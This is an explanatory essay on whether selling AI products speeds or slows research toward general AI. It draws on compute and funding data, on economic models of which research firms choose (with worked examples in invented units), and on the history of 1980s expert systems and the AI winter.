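# Do commercial AI products speed up or slow down progress toward general AI?

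## The question, and the ways a product can speed or slow research

Companies fund much of today's research in artificial intelligence (AI) by selling AI products or by persuading investors that they will sell them later. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, both started out more like research laboratories than ordinary software firms, and both now get part of their funding from customers. People who follow the field disagree about how this affects the research. Some think that customers' money buys computers and staff that no university could afford, so products bring more capable and more general AI sooner. Others think that customers mostly want improvements they can use this year, such as better meeting transcripts, and that working on these delays the harder research on systems that can do almost anything.

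### General systems, single features and the pull of customers

A system has general AI capabilities to the extent that it can do many kinds of intellectual work on its own, including work its makers did not specially build it for. For example, the same assistant might explain a tax letter and debug a spreadsheet. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) divides generality into levels and places a system that masters several different domains of work two levels below one that can do every mental task a person can.

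Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly an AI system that matches people across most intellectual work, though definitions differ. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, trace the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and propose comparing AI systems with a sample of adults on ten mental faculties, including memory and reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define it as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. On their scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects AGI as a target, arguing that human thinking is not general in any meaningful way, and focuses instead on how fast a system adapts to new tasks.

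Burnell and colleagues judge the whole system, including its tools, rather than the model alone. By that standard, engineers who connect a model to a web browser for paying customers may have made the system more general, though they would not have by a standard that considers only the model.

A separate AI feature is a function that a company builds and sells for one use, such as a phone's search box that finds photographs of dogs. An integrated system is one model or agent that handles many uses, such as a chatbot that looks at a photograph of a broken tap, names the part and drafts an email to the landlord. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan sorted companies along similar lines in a 2024 passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic built models and largely neglected products (OpenAI took six months to release an iPhone app for ChatGPT), while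 Google and Microsoft pushed AI into everything.

A product-focused incentive is pressure to choose work that will soon earn money from customers. For example, a team might drop an experiment on long-term memory because subscribers are complaining about the voice mode. Executives can feel this pressure too. According to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in late 2025 and told staff to improve ChatGPT even if other projects had to wait. But some of the projects he delayed were also commercial, including advertising and a personal assistant.

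### What the computers are doing

Customers and researchers compete most directly for compute, the computing capacity that a laboratory uses to train, test and run its models.

A laboratory makes a model by training it. Computers work through huge amounts of text and other data and adjust the billions of numbers inside the model until its answers improve. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, estimates that one large training run, for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, used 40,000 to 100,000 specialised chips for 90 to 165 days.

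Serving compute (also called external inference) runs the finished model for customers. Every question someone types into a chatbot uses a little of it, so the total grows with the number of users and how much they ask.

Research compute covers training and everything that leads up to it. Before a final run, laboratories test ideas at smaller scales, generate artificial data and train models they never release (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). The final runs behind OpenAI's released models took only about a tenth of its research and development compute in 2024.

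The same chips can often serve customers or train models. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, reported that Anthropic used most of its chips in one Amazon project to serve customers, ran training on a portion of them in the evening, and paused the training during the day when customers returned. Serving customers during the day therefore displaces research, but the revenue can buy more chips for the next year. Most of the argument about products concerns how much research that revenue adds compared with how much serving customers displaces.

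### Faster or slower than what?

Two people can agree on every fact about a laboratory and still give opposite answers, because they have different alternatives in mind.

If two laboratories have the same money but only one sells a chatbot, the product seems to slow that laboratory's research almost by definition. The other laboratory has no app to maintain and no customers using its chips during the day. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, has tried to be a laboratory that sells nothing. On its website, the company describes its work as "insulated from short-term commercial pressures".

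A laboratory without a product may find it hard to raise the same money. Sutskever's company had raised $3 billion by November 2025, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). Anthropic, which has products, had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026, according to share-offering documents cited in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). The companies and dates differ, so the gap can't be read as the effect of having a product. But it suggests that a fairer comparison for most laboratories is with the research they could have done on the smaller sum they would have raised if they had never planned to sell anything. By that comparison, a product can regularly distract researchers and still leave the research further ahead.

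The answer also depends on how much one imagines removing. Removing all AI products is a far bigger change than removing one firm's product while its rivals carry on. *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023) defended earlier work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and that OpenAI used for ChatGPT. In the comments, a critic guessed that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI. Christiano replied that people would have noticed what language models could do sooner or later, probably when GPT-4 came out, so one should ask how much investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long.

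The two then tried to estimate the size of the effect. Total investment in AI in 2023, on the critic's broad definition, was perhaps $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5%. Christiano thought that without the release of ChatGPT, AGI would come one to four weeks later. The critic said eight to sixteen weeks, reasoning that the money ChatGPT drew in was aimed more directly at AGI than most AI investment was, and that the product might have set off a race between Google and Microsoft. Both estimates are informed guesses that neither person could test. Both are also small for the most successful AI product of its day, because rivals were ready to do the same thing.

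### Four channels

Commercial AI products can affect research toward general AI by changing how much money and compute it gets, which directions it takes, what feedback users provide, and how other firms behave.

The most visible way products affect research is through money. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, from a group that studies the future of AI, lists revenue, investment and access to talented staff among the ways AI progress leads to further progress. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* expects investors to put in some money and see how the resulting products sell before deciding on the next, larger sum. If so, a laboratory with no products on sale has no sales to show them, and one whose product disappoints may lose funding.

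The direction of research means which problems and methods get the effort, as distinct from how much effort there is. Economists have built formal models of how firms choose this direction. *Finance and AI Timelines*, an essay from April 2025, argues that when investors start to demand profits, companies will move talent from AGI research to products such as customer-service agents, and progress will slow. The essay concedes that such products might eventually pay for the data centres that AGI needs, but later than investors would have. One reply pointed to Google, which makes large profits from its products and whose Gemini 2.5 model had just reached the front of the field. The essay's argument also assumes that customers want different skills from the ones that help AI research. Where they want the same skills, serving customers slows research much less.

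A milder form of the same pressure is haste. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* suggests that OpenAI could have spent more time and compute on training GPT-5, but probably chose not to because of market pressure. Even so, the total compute used to develop GPT-5, including experiments, was likely higher than for GPT-4.5. In this case, market pressure seems to have shortened one training run without reducing the research around it.

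A laboratory also learns from its users, whose conversations provide data and who find faults that tests miss. In the debate under Christiano's post, one participant argued that standard tests give little indication of how a chatbot will hold up against people who try to abuse it, and cited Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which users soon provoked into behaving badly. How much such lessons help general research depends on the product. *Why is OpenAI releasing products like Sora and Atlas?*, a question on an online forum, contrasts Sora, a social video app whose new AI model might at least teach OpenAI something, with Atlas, a web browser whose contribution was harder to see.

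The remaining channel runs through other firms, and it has several parts that pull in different directions.

- **Imitation.** A product on sale lets competitors study it, train their own models on its answers, or simply learn that the thing is possible. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if they could not follow so closely. That brings the followers forward. It moves the frontier itself only if the leaders respond.
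- **Rivalry.** They often do respond. Because leads are short, a company cannot live for long off one model, as Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* observes, and must improve it or compete on something else, such as how well it fits into other software. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, adds that a company that holds back risks losing customers, investors and its best researchers to rivals.
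- **Secrecy.** A firm with something to sell has reason to stop publishing. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, complained in a 2024 interview, which the blog New Savanna (2024) excerpts, that OpenAI had brought about the end of open publication at the frontier and had set off a burst of hype around language models. If other researchers must rediscover what one laboratory already knows, the field as a whole can slow down while that laboratory speeds up.

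### A simple account, in invented units

A little arithmetic makes the trade-off inside one laboratory easier to handle. Let G be the amount of general research that the laboratory gets done in a year, in units of money:

G = g(F + R − S − P) + sP

F is outside funding, R is revenue from customers, S is the cost of serving those customers, and P is the cost of product work, such as building apps. g is the share of the money left after S and P that goes to general research. The last term counts product work that also helps general research, and s is the fraction of P that does so. F, R and S represent money and compute, g represents most of the effect on direction, and s represents lessons from users. The formula describes only one laboratory, so it leaves out effects on other firms.

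All the numbers below are invented.

| Laboratory | F | R | S | P | g | s | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No product | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | – | 1.8 |
| Profitable product | 3 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 4.6 |
| Loss-making product | 2 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.66 |

The laboratory with no product has 2 units and spends nearly all of them on general research. The profitable product costs 6 units to build and serve, brings in 10, and attracts 1 more from investors. With the original 2 units, that leaves 7. General research gets 60% of them, or 4.2, and product work contributes the equivalent of another 0.4, for a total of 4.6. The laboratory with the product therefore does about two and a half times as much general research, even though it spends a much smaller share of its money on it.

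The product reduces general research only if g falls below 0.2, the value at which 7g + 0.4 equals 1.8. Managers could therefore divert up to four fifths of the remaining money to other purposes without doing less general research than they would have done with no product. But the company does less general research than a laboratory with the same money would. If a donor gave a laboratory the 9 units that the company has left after serving its customers (3 + 10 − 4), and the laboratory spent 90% of them on general research, G would be 8.1.

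The loss-making product takes in 1 unit and costs 2, so it uses up half the outside funding. Even if the managers devoted every remaining unit to general research, G would reach only 1.16, short of 1.8. With g at 0.5, outside funding would have to rise from 2 to about 4.3 for the product to leave research no worse off. A product that loses money can therefore speed research if it attracts enough extra investment.

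Nobody knows the value of s. Christiano's critic admitted to having "randomly guessed" that a dollar spent on AI applications brings AGI closer by a tenth as much as a dollar spent on AGI research, which would put s near 0.1. Using that figure lowers G for the profitable laboratory only from 4.6 to 4.4, but it would matter more for a company that spent most of its money on product work. An outsider also cannot determine g from a company's accounts, because spending labeled as research may include a good deal of work on the next version of what the company sells.

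The formula leaves out diminishing returns. As ChinaTalk notes, each step up in AI capability requires multiplying the compute used, so two and a half times the research brings less than two and a half times the progress. If each step needed ten times the resources of the last (another invented figure), the profitable laboratory would be about two fifths of a step ahead of the one without a product. Diminishing returns also shrink the setback when a product reduces research.

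It also leaves out delays. A laboratory pays for product work before the revenue arrives, and new computing capacity takes time to come into use. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Its revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. The loss-making and profitable rows of the table may therefore describe the same company at two dates, and judging the product by the early date alone would be premature.

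The most awkward omission is that G counts all spending on general research as progress, whatever method it funds. Products tend to fund more work on the method that produced them. If that method cannot lead to AGI, a larger G may bring little besides better products, and may draw researchers away from the idea that would have worked. Sutskever said in November 2025 that an age of scaling, which had begun in 2020, was giving way to a new age of research. Models have improved quickly since then, which counts against the most pessimistic reading of his remark but doesn't show how far the current method can go.

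## Economic theory of which research firms choose, 1959 to 2021

Economists were asking whether firms spend their research money on the right problems long before companies sold chatbots. Most of their models were about drugs, machines and materials, but they also apply to an AI company choosing between a product it can sell soon and an advance that may earn far more but take much longer.

### Research that other firms can use, 1959 to 1962

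Richard Nelson, an economist at the RAND Corporation, argued in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959) that private firms spend too little on basic research, which aims at understanding rather than at a particular product. The benefits are often in areas far from the original subject. At the chemical company DuPont, a basic study of long molecules led to the invention of nylon after the researchers noticed that they could draw the molten material into threads. DuPont could profit from this unexpected discovery because it already sold many kinds of products. Such a discovery at a single-product firm would usually benefit somebody else, so Nelson expected basic research mainly from firms with a wide range of products.

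Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) generalized the argument. Research is risky, and nobody can sell full insurance against its failure, because an insured inventor has less reason to try hard. The results are also difficult to own. A buyer can't judge what information is worth without seeing it, and after seeing it has no need to pay. Both problems are worst for basic research, whose only output is an input to other research. Arrow thought a large company running many small projects could act as its own insurer, though imperfectly.

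A small calculation with invented numbers shows how copying can change what a firm builds. Suppose that a project is worth v on the day it succeeds and has a steady chance of succeeding, at rate k a year. If the firm discounts future money at rate r a year, the project is worth this much today:

kv/(r + k)

If r is 0.05, a quick AI feature with v = 10 and k = 0.5, which takes two years on average, is worth 9.1. A general advance with v = 50 and k = 0.1, which takes ten years on average, is worth 33.3. A firm that keeps all the gains works on the advance. But if rivals copy the advance and the firm keeps only a fifth of its value, the advance is worth 6.7 to the firm, so the firm builds the feature instead. The advance is still worth 33.3 to the firm, its rivals and their customers together.

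The firm prefers the advance only if it keeps at least about 27% of the advance's value, assuming nobody copies the feature. If rivals copied both equally, the firm would choose the advance again, so its choice depends on whether general advances are easier to copy than features.

Arrow also argued that a monopolist with a profitable product gains less from an invention than an outside inventor could. Suppose customers buy 100 − p units at a price of p, and each unit costs 60 to make. A monopolist charges 80, sells 20 units and earns 400. If an invention cuts the cost to 10, the monopolist charges 55, sells 45 units and earns 2,025, a gain of 1,625. An outside inventor who licensed the same method to a competitive industry could collect the whole 2,025 in royalties, all of it new income, whereas 400 of the monopolist's new profit replaces what it already earned.

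The monopolist's incentive to invent gets closer to the outsider's as the invention gets larger, although people often take the argument to mean that incumbents avoid radical inventions in particular. If the invention cut the cost only from 60 to 59, the monopolist would gain about 20 and the outside inventor 40, or half as much for the monopolist. From the larger invention, the monopolist gains four fifths as much as the outsider. A company with a profitable search engine therefore has some reason to go slowly on an AI system that would replace it, but the old profits matter less as the advance gets larger. Arrow's monopolist also faces no possible entrants. Arrow classed a temporary lead that newcomers can overturn as closer to competition, and the short leads of frontier laboratories look more like that.

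Arrow did find a tentative bias against major inventions, for a different reason. After the big cost cut, customers pay 55 instead of the old competitive price of 60, and the inventor gets none of that saving. After the small cut, the price stays at 60 and the inventor gets the entire gain.

### Habit, and technologies with many uses, 1991 to 1995

March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, explained how an organisation can drift away from long-term research without anyone deciding to. March used "exploitation" for getting better at what the organisation already does and "exploration" for trying something new. Exploitation brings results sooner and more reliably, and each success makes the organisation more skilled at the same activity, which makes the next success more likely. For example, a team that customers praise for its voice mode becomes good at building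 voice modes, and a new idea about memory then has to compete with work the team already does well.

In the example, a higher discount rate can represent a longer wait for the returns. If the firm discounts at 30% a year instead of 5%, the feature is worth 6.3 and the advance 12.5. The advance is still worth more, and would be at any discount rate, because k times v is 5 for both projects. But the firm now has to keep more than half of the advance's value to prefer the advance, up from 27%. If the feature's v were 20 instead of 10, the firm would choose the feature at any discount rate above 30%, even if it kept all of the advance's value.

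March also described an opposing force. In a contest between two organisations with bell-shaped ranges of possible results, only a higher average improves the odds of coming first. As the number of rivals grows, variability matters more, and in the limit the average is irrelevant. A laboratory that has to beat a dozen others to the best model therefore has reason to gamble on an unusual method. Reliability helps an organisation that is trying not to finish last. A laboratory's attitude to risk may therefore depend on whether it is trying to come first or to keep its existing customers.

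*General Purpose Technologies* (1995), by Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, gives the main theoretical reason to expect products to speed up general research. A general purpose technology is one that many industries use, that keeps improving, and that makes invention in those industries more worthwhile. Their examples include the steam engine, the electric motor and semiconductors. In their model, one sector improves the general technology while many others build applications on it. For example, a better chip makes it worth writing better software, which sells more chips and so makes it worth designing an even better chip.

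Both sides still invest too little and too late in this model, because the chip maker doesn't receive all the value that its customers create, and the customers don't receive all the value that they create for the chip maker. Application builders also ignore their effects on one another. A software firm that increases demand for chips helps pay for improvements that every other user gets, but it has no reason to count that benefit. The shortfall is relative to an economy in which everyone coordinates. Selling applications still raises the return on general research compared with having none.

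If the advance in the example serves two markets of equal size instead of one, it is worth 13.3 to the firm, comfortably more than the feature, even though rivals still leave the firm only a fifth of the advance's value. Serving more markets can make up for a lot of copying, provided that one system can serve them all.

### When research should move from universities to firms, 2006 to 2008

Nelson later took back part of the 1959 argument, which had partly accepted the usual view that basic research goes on with little thought of practical use. In *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*, Nelson (2006) credited this change to work on the history of the transistor. William Shockley's team at Bell Laboratories had built a semiconductor amplifier that worked, but not in the way they had predicted. Trying to explain why led Shockley to new theory about semiconductors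 and a Nobel Prize. Nelson included computer science among the fields where researchers seek deep understanding with practical problems in mind. In such fields, an unexplained fault in a product can lead to basic research.

Nelson also came to doubt that inventors can assign their projects the probabilities that the formula above requires, because in many cases nobody had imagined the path that research eventually took. If they can't, progress depends on many people trying competing ideas, and Nelson worried about patents that let one owner decide who may build on a scientific finding.

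Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, asked whether universities would still be useful if copying were not a problem. They assumed that a firm can buy full ownership of an idea at any stage. A product brings in V only if every stage in a series succeeds. At each stage, scientists who take the useful approach succeed with probability p, but they prefer that approach only with probability α and otherwise would rather work on something else.

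A university lets them choose and pays a wage of R. A firm can order them to take the useful approach, but it has to pay more to make up for the lost freedom. Its wage is R + (1 − α)z, where z is what a scientist needs in return for doing the less attractive work. With one scientist on the final stage, the two expected payoffs are:

- Firm: pV − R − (1 − α)z
- University: αpV − R

The difference is (1 − α)(pV − z), so the firm does better exactly when pV is greater than z. At an earlier stage, V is replaced by the value of reaching the next stage, which is much smaller. If a drug will be worth $10 billion after ten successful stages, and the last nine have a one-in-a-thousand chance of all working, finishing the first is worth only about $10 million, so salaries affect the choice. In the model, it is therefore best to start research in a university and move it to a firm later, and never best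 to move it from a firm to a university.

With one scientist at each stage, moving a project to a firm too early wastes money on wages but never lowers the chance of success once the project has started, and usually raises it because the scientist stays on the task. When employers choose how many scientists to hire, moving too early can lower the chance of success. In an eight-stage example with p = 0.1, α = 0.5 and V = 100, the best plan keeps the first three stages in a university and succeeds with probability 0.078. If a firm takes over after the first stage, the probability falls to 0.044. At the second stage, the firm hires the equivalent of only 2.1 scientists and has a 20% chance of success, compared with 50% at the university.

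This example heavily favours universities because it sets academic pay at zero and lets them hire without limit. The real pay gap is smaller. Aghion and colleagues cite a study of biologists with several job offers, which estimated that they gave up roughly 20 to 30% of salary for scientific freedom. The model also leaves out equipment. A university that pays its researchers less still needs chips for a large training run, so the argument fits early ideas that need people and time better than experiments that need a data centre.

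An extension of the model is closer to the choice between features and general research. Suppose a firm owns an idea that could lead to an applied product in two stages or a more basic one in five. The basic project may be worth more than the applied one at academic wages but lose money at the firm's wages. In that case, the firm puts all its scientists on the applied project and drops the basic one, even though it could run both. Aghion and colleagues conclude that leaving the idea open to academics would produce at least some work on both projects.

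### Too little variety, too much haste and crowded fields, 2011 to 2021

So far, the firm has mostly been choosing alone. Later models ask what happens when many researchers choose at once.

Acemoglu (2011), in *Diversity and Technological Progress*, considered technologies that people don't use yet but may need later. A researcher who improves today's technology can sell the improvement now, but one who improves an alternative may have to wait for a market, and by then someone else is likely to have produced a better version. Researchers therefore crowd into the technology in current use. The economy would grow faster if a planner spread them more widely. Researchers with unusual interests partly fix the problem by working on alternatives even when that isn't the most profitable choice. The model gives some support to the worry, which some critics raised about language models after ChatGPT,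 that products built on one AI method will leave too little research on the others.

In Kevin Bryan and Jorge Lemus's *The Direction of Innovation* (2017), firms err by racing toward easy inventions and by undervaluing inventions that mostly help other people's later work. Racing can lead firms to choose the wrong research even when nobody copies anything. Suppose two firms can each pursue the advance from the earlier example (v = 50, k = 0.1) or a quick substitute (v = 30, k = 0.5), and the first success of either kind takes the whole market. Each firm's expected value is kv divided by the sum of r, its own k and its rival's k.

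| This firm works on | Rival works on the advance | Rival works on the substitute |
|---|---|---|
| The advance | 20 | 7.7 |
| The substitute | 23.1 | 14.3 |

Whatever its rival does, each firm earns more by choosing the substitute. Both therefore choose it and expect 14.3 each, when they could have expected 20 each by both staying with the advance. A single company that owned both teams would keep them on the advance. These numbers are again invented, and the race would matter less if the winner could pursue the advance afterwards. Bryan and Lemus do allow one invention to lead to others. They find that ordinary patents and prizes can make the direction of research worse, because a policy that got the direction right would have to account for inventions that nobody ends up making.

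Hugo Hopenhayn and Francesco Squintani, in *On the Direction of Innovation* (2021), found that competition puts too many researchers into the most promising fields. A researcher who enters such a field considers the chance of winning but ignores that each win takes a problem away from the others. In the original example of the advance and the feature, any number of firms can now chase the advance, and the first to succeed takes everything. Each firm could instead build its own feature worth 9.1. A firm chasing the advance alone expects 33.3. Two firms expect 20 each, and five expect 9.1 each, so firms keep joining until there are five.

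The second firm raises the total value of work on the advance by only 6.7, less than the value of the feature it could have built. The five projects would be worth a total of 69.7 if one firm worked on the advance and four built features. When all five work on the advance, the total is 45.5, the same as if they all built features. Hopenhayn and Squintani similarly prove that crowding can eliminate all the extra value of the better field.

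In this example, crowding wastes value but cuts the average wait for the advance from ten years to two. Crowding therefore brings general AI sooner if that is the field that looks most promising, but it both wastes value and delays general AI if firms crowd into a method that can't lead to it.

### A test with cancer trials

Research that firms decided against is difficult to observe. Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams found a way to infer some of it in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (2015). Drug companies usually apply for patents before they test a drug on patients, and the patent's term starts at the application. Showing that a drug helps patients live longer takes much more time if the patients were likely to survive for years anyway. The paper compares two prostate cancer trials. The trial for advanced disease followed patients for a median of 12.8 months, and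 the trial for disease that had not spread followed them for 9.1 years. A drug for early cancer therefore reaches the market with less of its patent left, and any impatient investor has to wait longer.

The three economists matched clinical trials from 1973 to 2011 with survival rates for different types and stages of cancer. They counted about 12,000 trials for patients whose cancer had spread to other organs, roughly 10% of whom survive five years. They counted only about 6,000 for patients with localised cancer, roughly 70% of whom survive that long. Across types and stages, there was about 9% less research when the five-year survival rate was 10 percentage points higher.

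Two comparisons suggest that greater demand or better science in late-stage cancer does not fully explain why companies do more research on it. The link between long survival and less research disappears for blood cancers, where regulators often accept quicker evidence, such as blood counts, in place of survival. The link is also weaker in publicly funded trials than in trials that companies pay for. The economists estimate that American patients diagnosed in 2003 alone lost about 890,000 years of life because of the missing research.

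This is good evidence that companies avoid slow projects when slowness costs them money, but it doesn't cleanly separate impatience from the effect of patents running down during research. Timing also works differently in AI. A laboratory that keeps a method secret starts losing its advantage when the method leaks or the model goes on sale, however long the research took. It may also learn within weeks whether an experiment worked. The cancer result therefore applies best to AI projects that would take years to show measurable progress.

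### When the theory predicts delay, and when it predicts speed

In these models, products delay general AI when rivals can copy general advances more easily than features, when managers or investors need returns soon, or when a quick substitute can win the market before the advance is ready. They speed it up when one general technology serves many markets and its maker captures a good part of the gains in those markets. Large firms help because, as Nelson and Arrow argued, they have more uses for unexpected results and can survive more failures. A large firm can also keep two teams from racing each other to the lesser product. Its existing profits weaken its motive to innovate, but less for a major advance than for a minor one.

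The conditions can also offset each other. With a fifth of the value in each of two markets, the firm in the example chose the advance, which was worth 13.3, over the feature, which was worth 9.1. If its investors become less patient and its discount rate rises from 5% to 30%, the advance falls to 5 and the feature only to 6.3, so the firm builds the feature even though the technology and the customers are the same.

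## Expert systems, the funding collapse and two opposite predictions, 1980 to 2010

Companies first sold AI on a large scale in the 1980s. Most of these products were expert systems, programs that copy a specialist's decisions on one kind of problem by following rules the specialist supplied. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) repeats the usual estimate that investment reached about $1 billion in 1985. A few years later the market collapsed and an AI winter began, a period when funding and interest fell sharply after AI failed to meet expectations. The details complicate the apparent conclusion that products set research back.

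### How an expert system works

An expert system has two parts. The knowledge base is a list of IF–THEN rules about a subject, and the inference engine is the program that applies them. MYCIN, which a Stanford team built in the 1970s to advise doctors on bacterial infections, began with 200 rules. Nilsson (2010), in *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence*, prints one that runs roughly as follows:

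- IF the organism is gram-negative (it doesn't hold a standard laboratory stain), is shaped like a rod and grows without oxygen, THEN there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is bacteroides.

MYCIN usually worked backward from a possible conclusion. To find out whether an organism was bacteroides, it looked for rules that ended in that conclusion, and then for rules that could settle each of their conditions. When no rule could settle a condition, such as the organism's shape, the program prompted the doctor for the answer. If the doctor asked why the shape mattered, the program displayed the conclusion it was trying to establish.

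Rules could also form chains. One rule in PROSPECTOR, a system for geologists, linked rocks with crystal-shaped cavities to sulfide minerals. Another linked the mineral barite, when it lay over sulfides, to a possible large sulfide deposit. If a geologist reported barite above rocks with such cavities, the two rules together would suggest a possible deposit, which neither could do alone.

Adding rules was harder than it looked. The 0.6 in the MYCIN rule measures an expert's confidence and is not quite a probability. When two rules supported the same conclusion with confidence x and y, MYCIN combined them as x + y − xy, so two rules at 0.6 gave 0.84. This was reasonable if the rules rested on separate evidence, but if both depended on the same laboratory test, the program counted that test twice. Such overlaps became more common as rule sets grew, and engineers adjusted the numbers in old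 rules whenever they added new ones.

Engineers could reuse the inference engine for a new task, but not the rules. William van Melle removed the medical rules from MYCIN to make EMYCIN, which other people filled with rules for tax planning or structural engineering. For each new task, a "knowledge engineer" had to interview specialists, write draft rules, run them on test cases, trace every mistake to the rule that caused it, and ask the specialists what was wrong.

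The finished systems were brittle, meaning that they failed without warning on anything their rules didn't cover. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, is said to have given MYCIN the case of a male patient who had undergone amniocentesis, a test performed during pregnancy. MYCIN accepted the case because nobody had thought to add a rule saying that men don't get pregnant.

### What XCON earned, and why few others could copy it

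The best-known commercial success was XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University designed for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation. Digital sold its VAX computers in many combinations of parts, and XCON worked out from each order which parts the machine needed and how they fitted together. It went into use in 1980, and its first release had 480 rules. By 1989 XCON and its sister systems had about 17,500 rules, and Digital estimated their net return at more than $40 million a year.

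According to the historian Thomas Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, Digital also had 59 technical staff maintaining the rules and the software around them. That is about one person for every 300 rules. If each person cost $100,000 a year, an invented figure, upkeep would come to $5.9 million a year, which Digital could easily afford. But the number of rules depends mostly on the variety of products, while the savings depend on the number of orders. A manufacturer with equally varied products and a tenth of Digital's orders would need similar upkeep but save only about $4.6 million, so it would lose money. Haigh reports that few companies could sustain such a team, particularly since a shortage of specialists had pushed up wages.

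Many smaller systems did work. Nilsson mentions a list of more than 130 in use in the mid to late 1980s, including one that advised farmers on selling grain. The business information company Dun & Bradstreet had a credit-rating system with about 800 rules, and the company's analysts agreed with 98.5% of its results. Even so, the business as a whole "never grew to be very large", according to Software Memories' *AI memories*, an account by someone who worked with AI vendors at the time.

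Companies that tried to sell the general-purpose part of expert systems did badly. Teknowledge, IntelliCorp and others offered "shells", which were inference engines like EMYCIN that customers could fill with their own rules. Senator explains that customers wanted finished systems for their own industry, since collecting the knowledge was the main expense. Nilsson adds that clients could build their own expert systems fairly easily, so many of the companies closed or had to change their business.

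So it was hard to build a business on the part of the technology that every customer could use, and the expensive part was useful for only one task. This is nearly the opposite of the general purpose technology in Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model, where sales in one industry pay for improvements that help the others. If a bank paid for 800 rules about credit, almost none of that work helped a hospital. In the formula for a laboratory's general research, s (the fraction of product work that also helps general research) was close to zero.

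Relational databases, which store information in linked tables, came out of university and industrial laboratories at about the same time as expert systems. Young companies with close ties to universities sold them too, and one of those companies, Oracle, became one of the world's most successful businesses. A database company could sell the same program to an airline and a bank, and the customers filled in their own data without hiring a new kind of expert.

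The same effect hurt the makers of Lisp machines. Most AI researchers programmed in Lisp, and two companies with roots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Symbolics and Lisp Machines, Inc., sold expensive computers designed to run it quickly. Sun and Apollo sold general-purpose workstations to far more customers. Those sales could fund faster improvement, and the specialised machines fell behind.

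### Public money, and the same disappointment

Governments spent heavily on AI as well. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers that could reason from large stores of knowledge and converse in ordinary language. It cost 54.2 billion yen, or roughly $380 million. Computers of the day could make around 100,000 logical inferences per second, and the planners wanted at least a thousand times as many.

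The project's researchers built a machine with 512 processors, but commercial workstations soon outperformed it, and their software had no notable uses. One visiting researcher, Evan Tick, admired the basic research but thought it had perhaps been a mistake to combine it with transferring advanced technology to industry.

The United States responded with Strategic Computing, which the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began in 1983. DARPA promoted it to Congress by promising direct military uses. One of the test cases was a self-driving vehicle, which DARPA abandoned at the end of 1987. Between 1987 and 1989, DARPA's budget for basic AI and Strategic Computing fell from $47 million to $31 million, though funding for Carnegie Mellon's speech and vehicle research increased.

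Membership of the main American AI society rose with the boom, from about 5,000 in the early 1980s to 16,421 in 1987, then fell to between 4,000 and 5,000 by 1996. Most of the newcomers were from companies and government agencies and wanted to find out what AI could do for them, so the fall is better evidence of declining interest among customers than among researchers.

The length of the winter depends on how it is measured. Senator dates it from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s and counts an earlier winter in the 1970s. Haigh thinks it lasted two decades and denies there was an earlier one, arguing in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM) that the research community grew steadily through the 1970s.

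### Did products cause the winter?

At the main American AI conference in 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale University described a "deep unease" among colleagues who had worked in the field for more than a few years. They worried that expectations were too high and that this would end in disaster. By then companies would hire almost anyone with a few months of AI experience.

The case that commercial products slowed progress toward general AI starts with talent moving into specialised work. *Eye on the Prize* (Nilsson, 1995) described a shift in the field from general problem-solving programs toward "performance programs", which were good at one specialised task. When those programs disappointed their buyers, researchers who had never sold anything suffered too. *Between the Booms* (Haigh, Communications of the ACM) reports that grants became harder to get and that graduate students and young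 researchers had fewer openings. Attendance at AI conferences fell from its peak in 1986 until about 1999. Funders also came to prefer specific applications, such as image understanding, over general approaches. Rodney Brooks, who took over MIT's AI laboratory in 1997, complained of "a retreat into specialized subproblems".

All of this happened, but the retreat began before there was much to sell. During the late 1960s and 1970s, researchers had concluded that even simple tasks required a program to have a great deal of knowledge as well as powerful general reasoning. The pressure for quick results was also older than the market, and a government office can evidently create much the same incentive as a customer. George Heilmeier, who became DARPA's director in 1975, wanted AI research to solve military problems, with a detailed plan and milestones. He ended DARPA's programme on understanding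 speech because none of its systems worked in real time or handled a large enough vocabulary.

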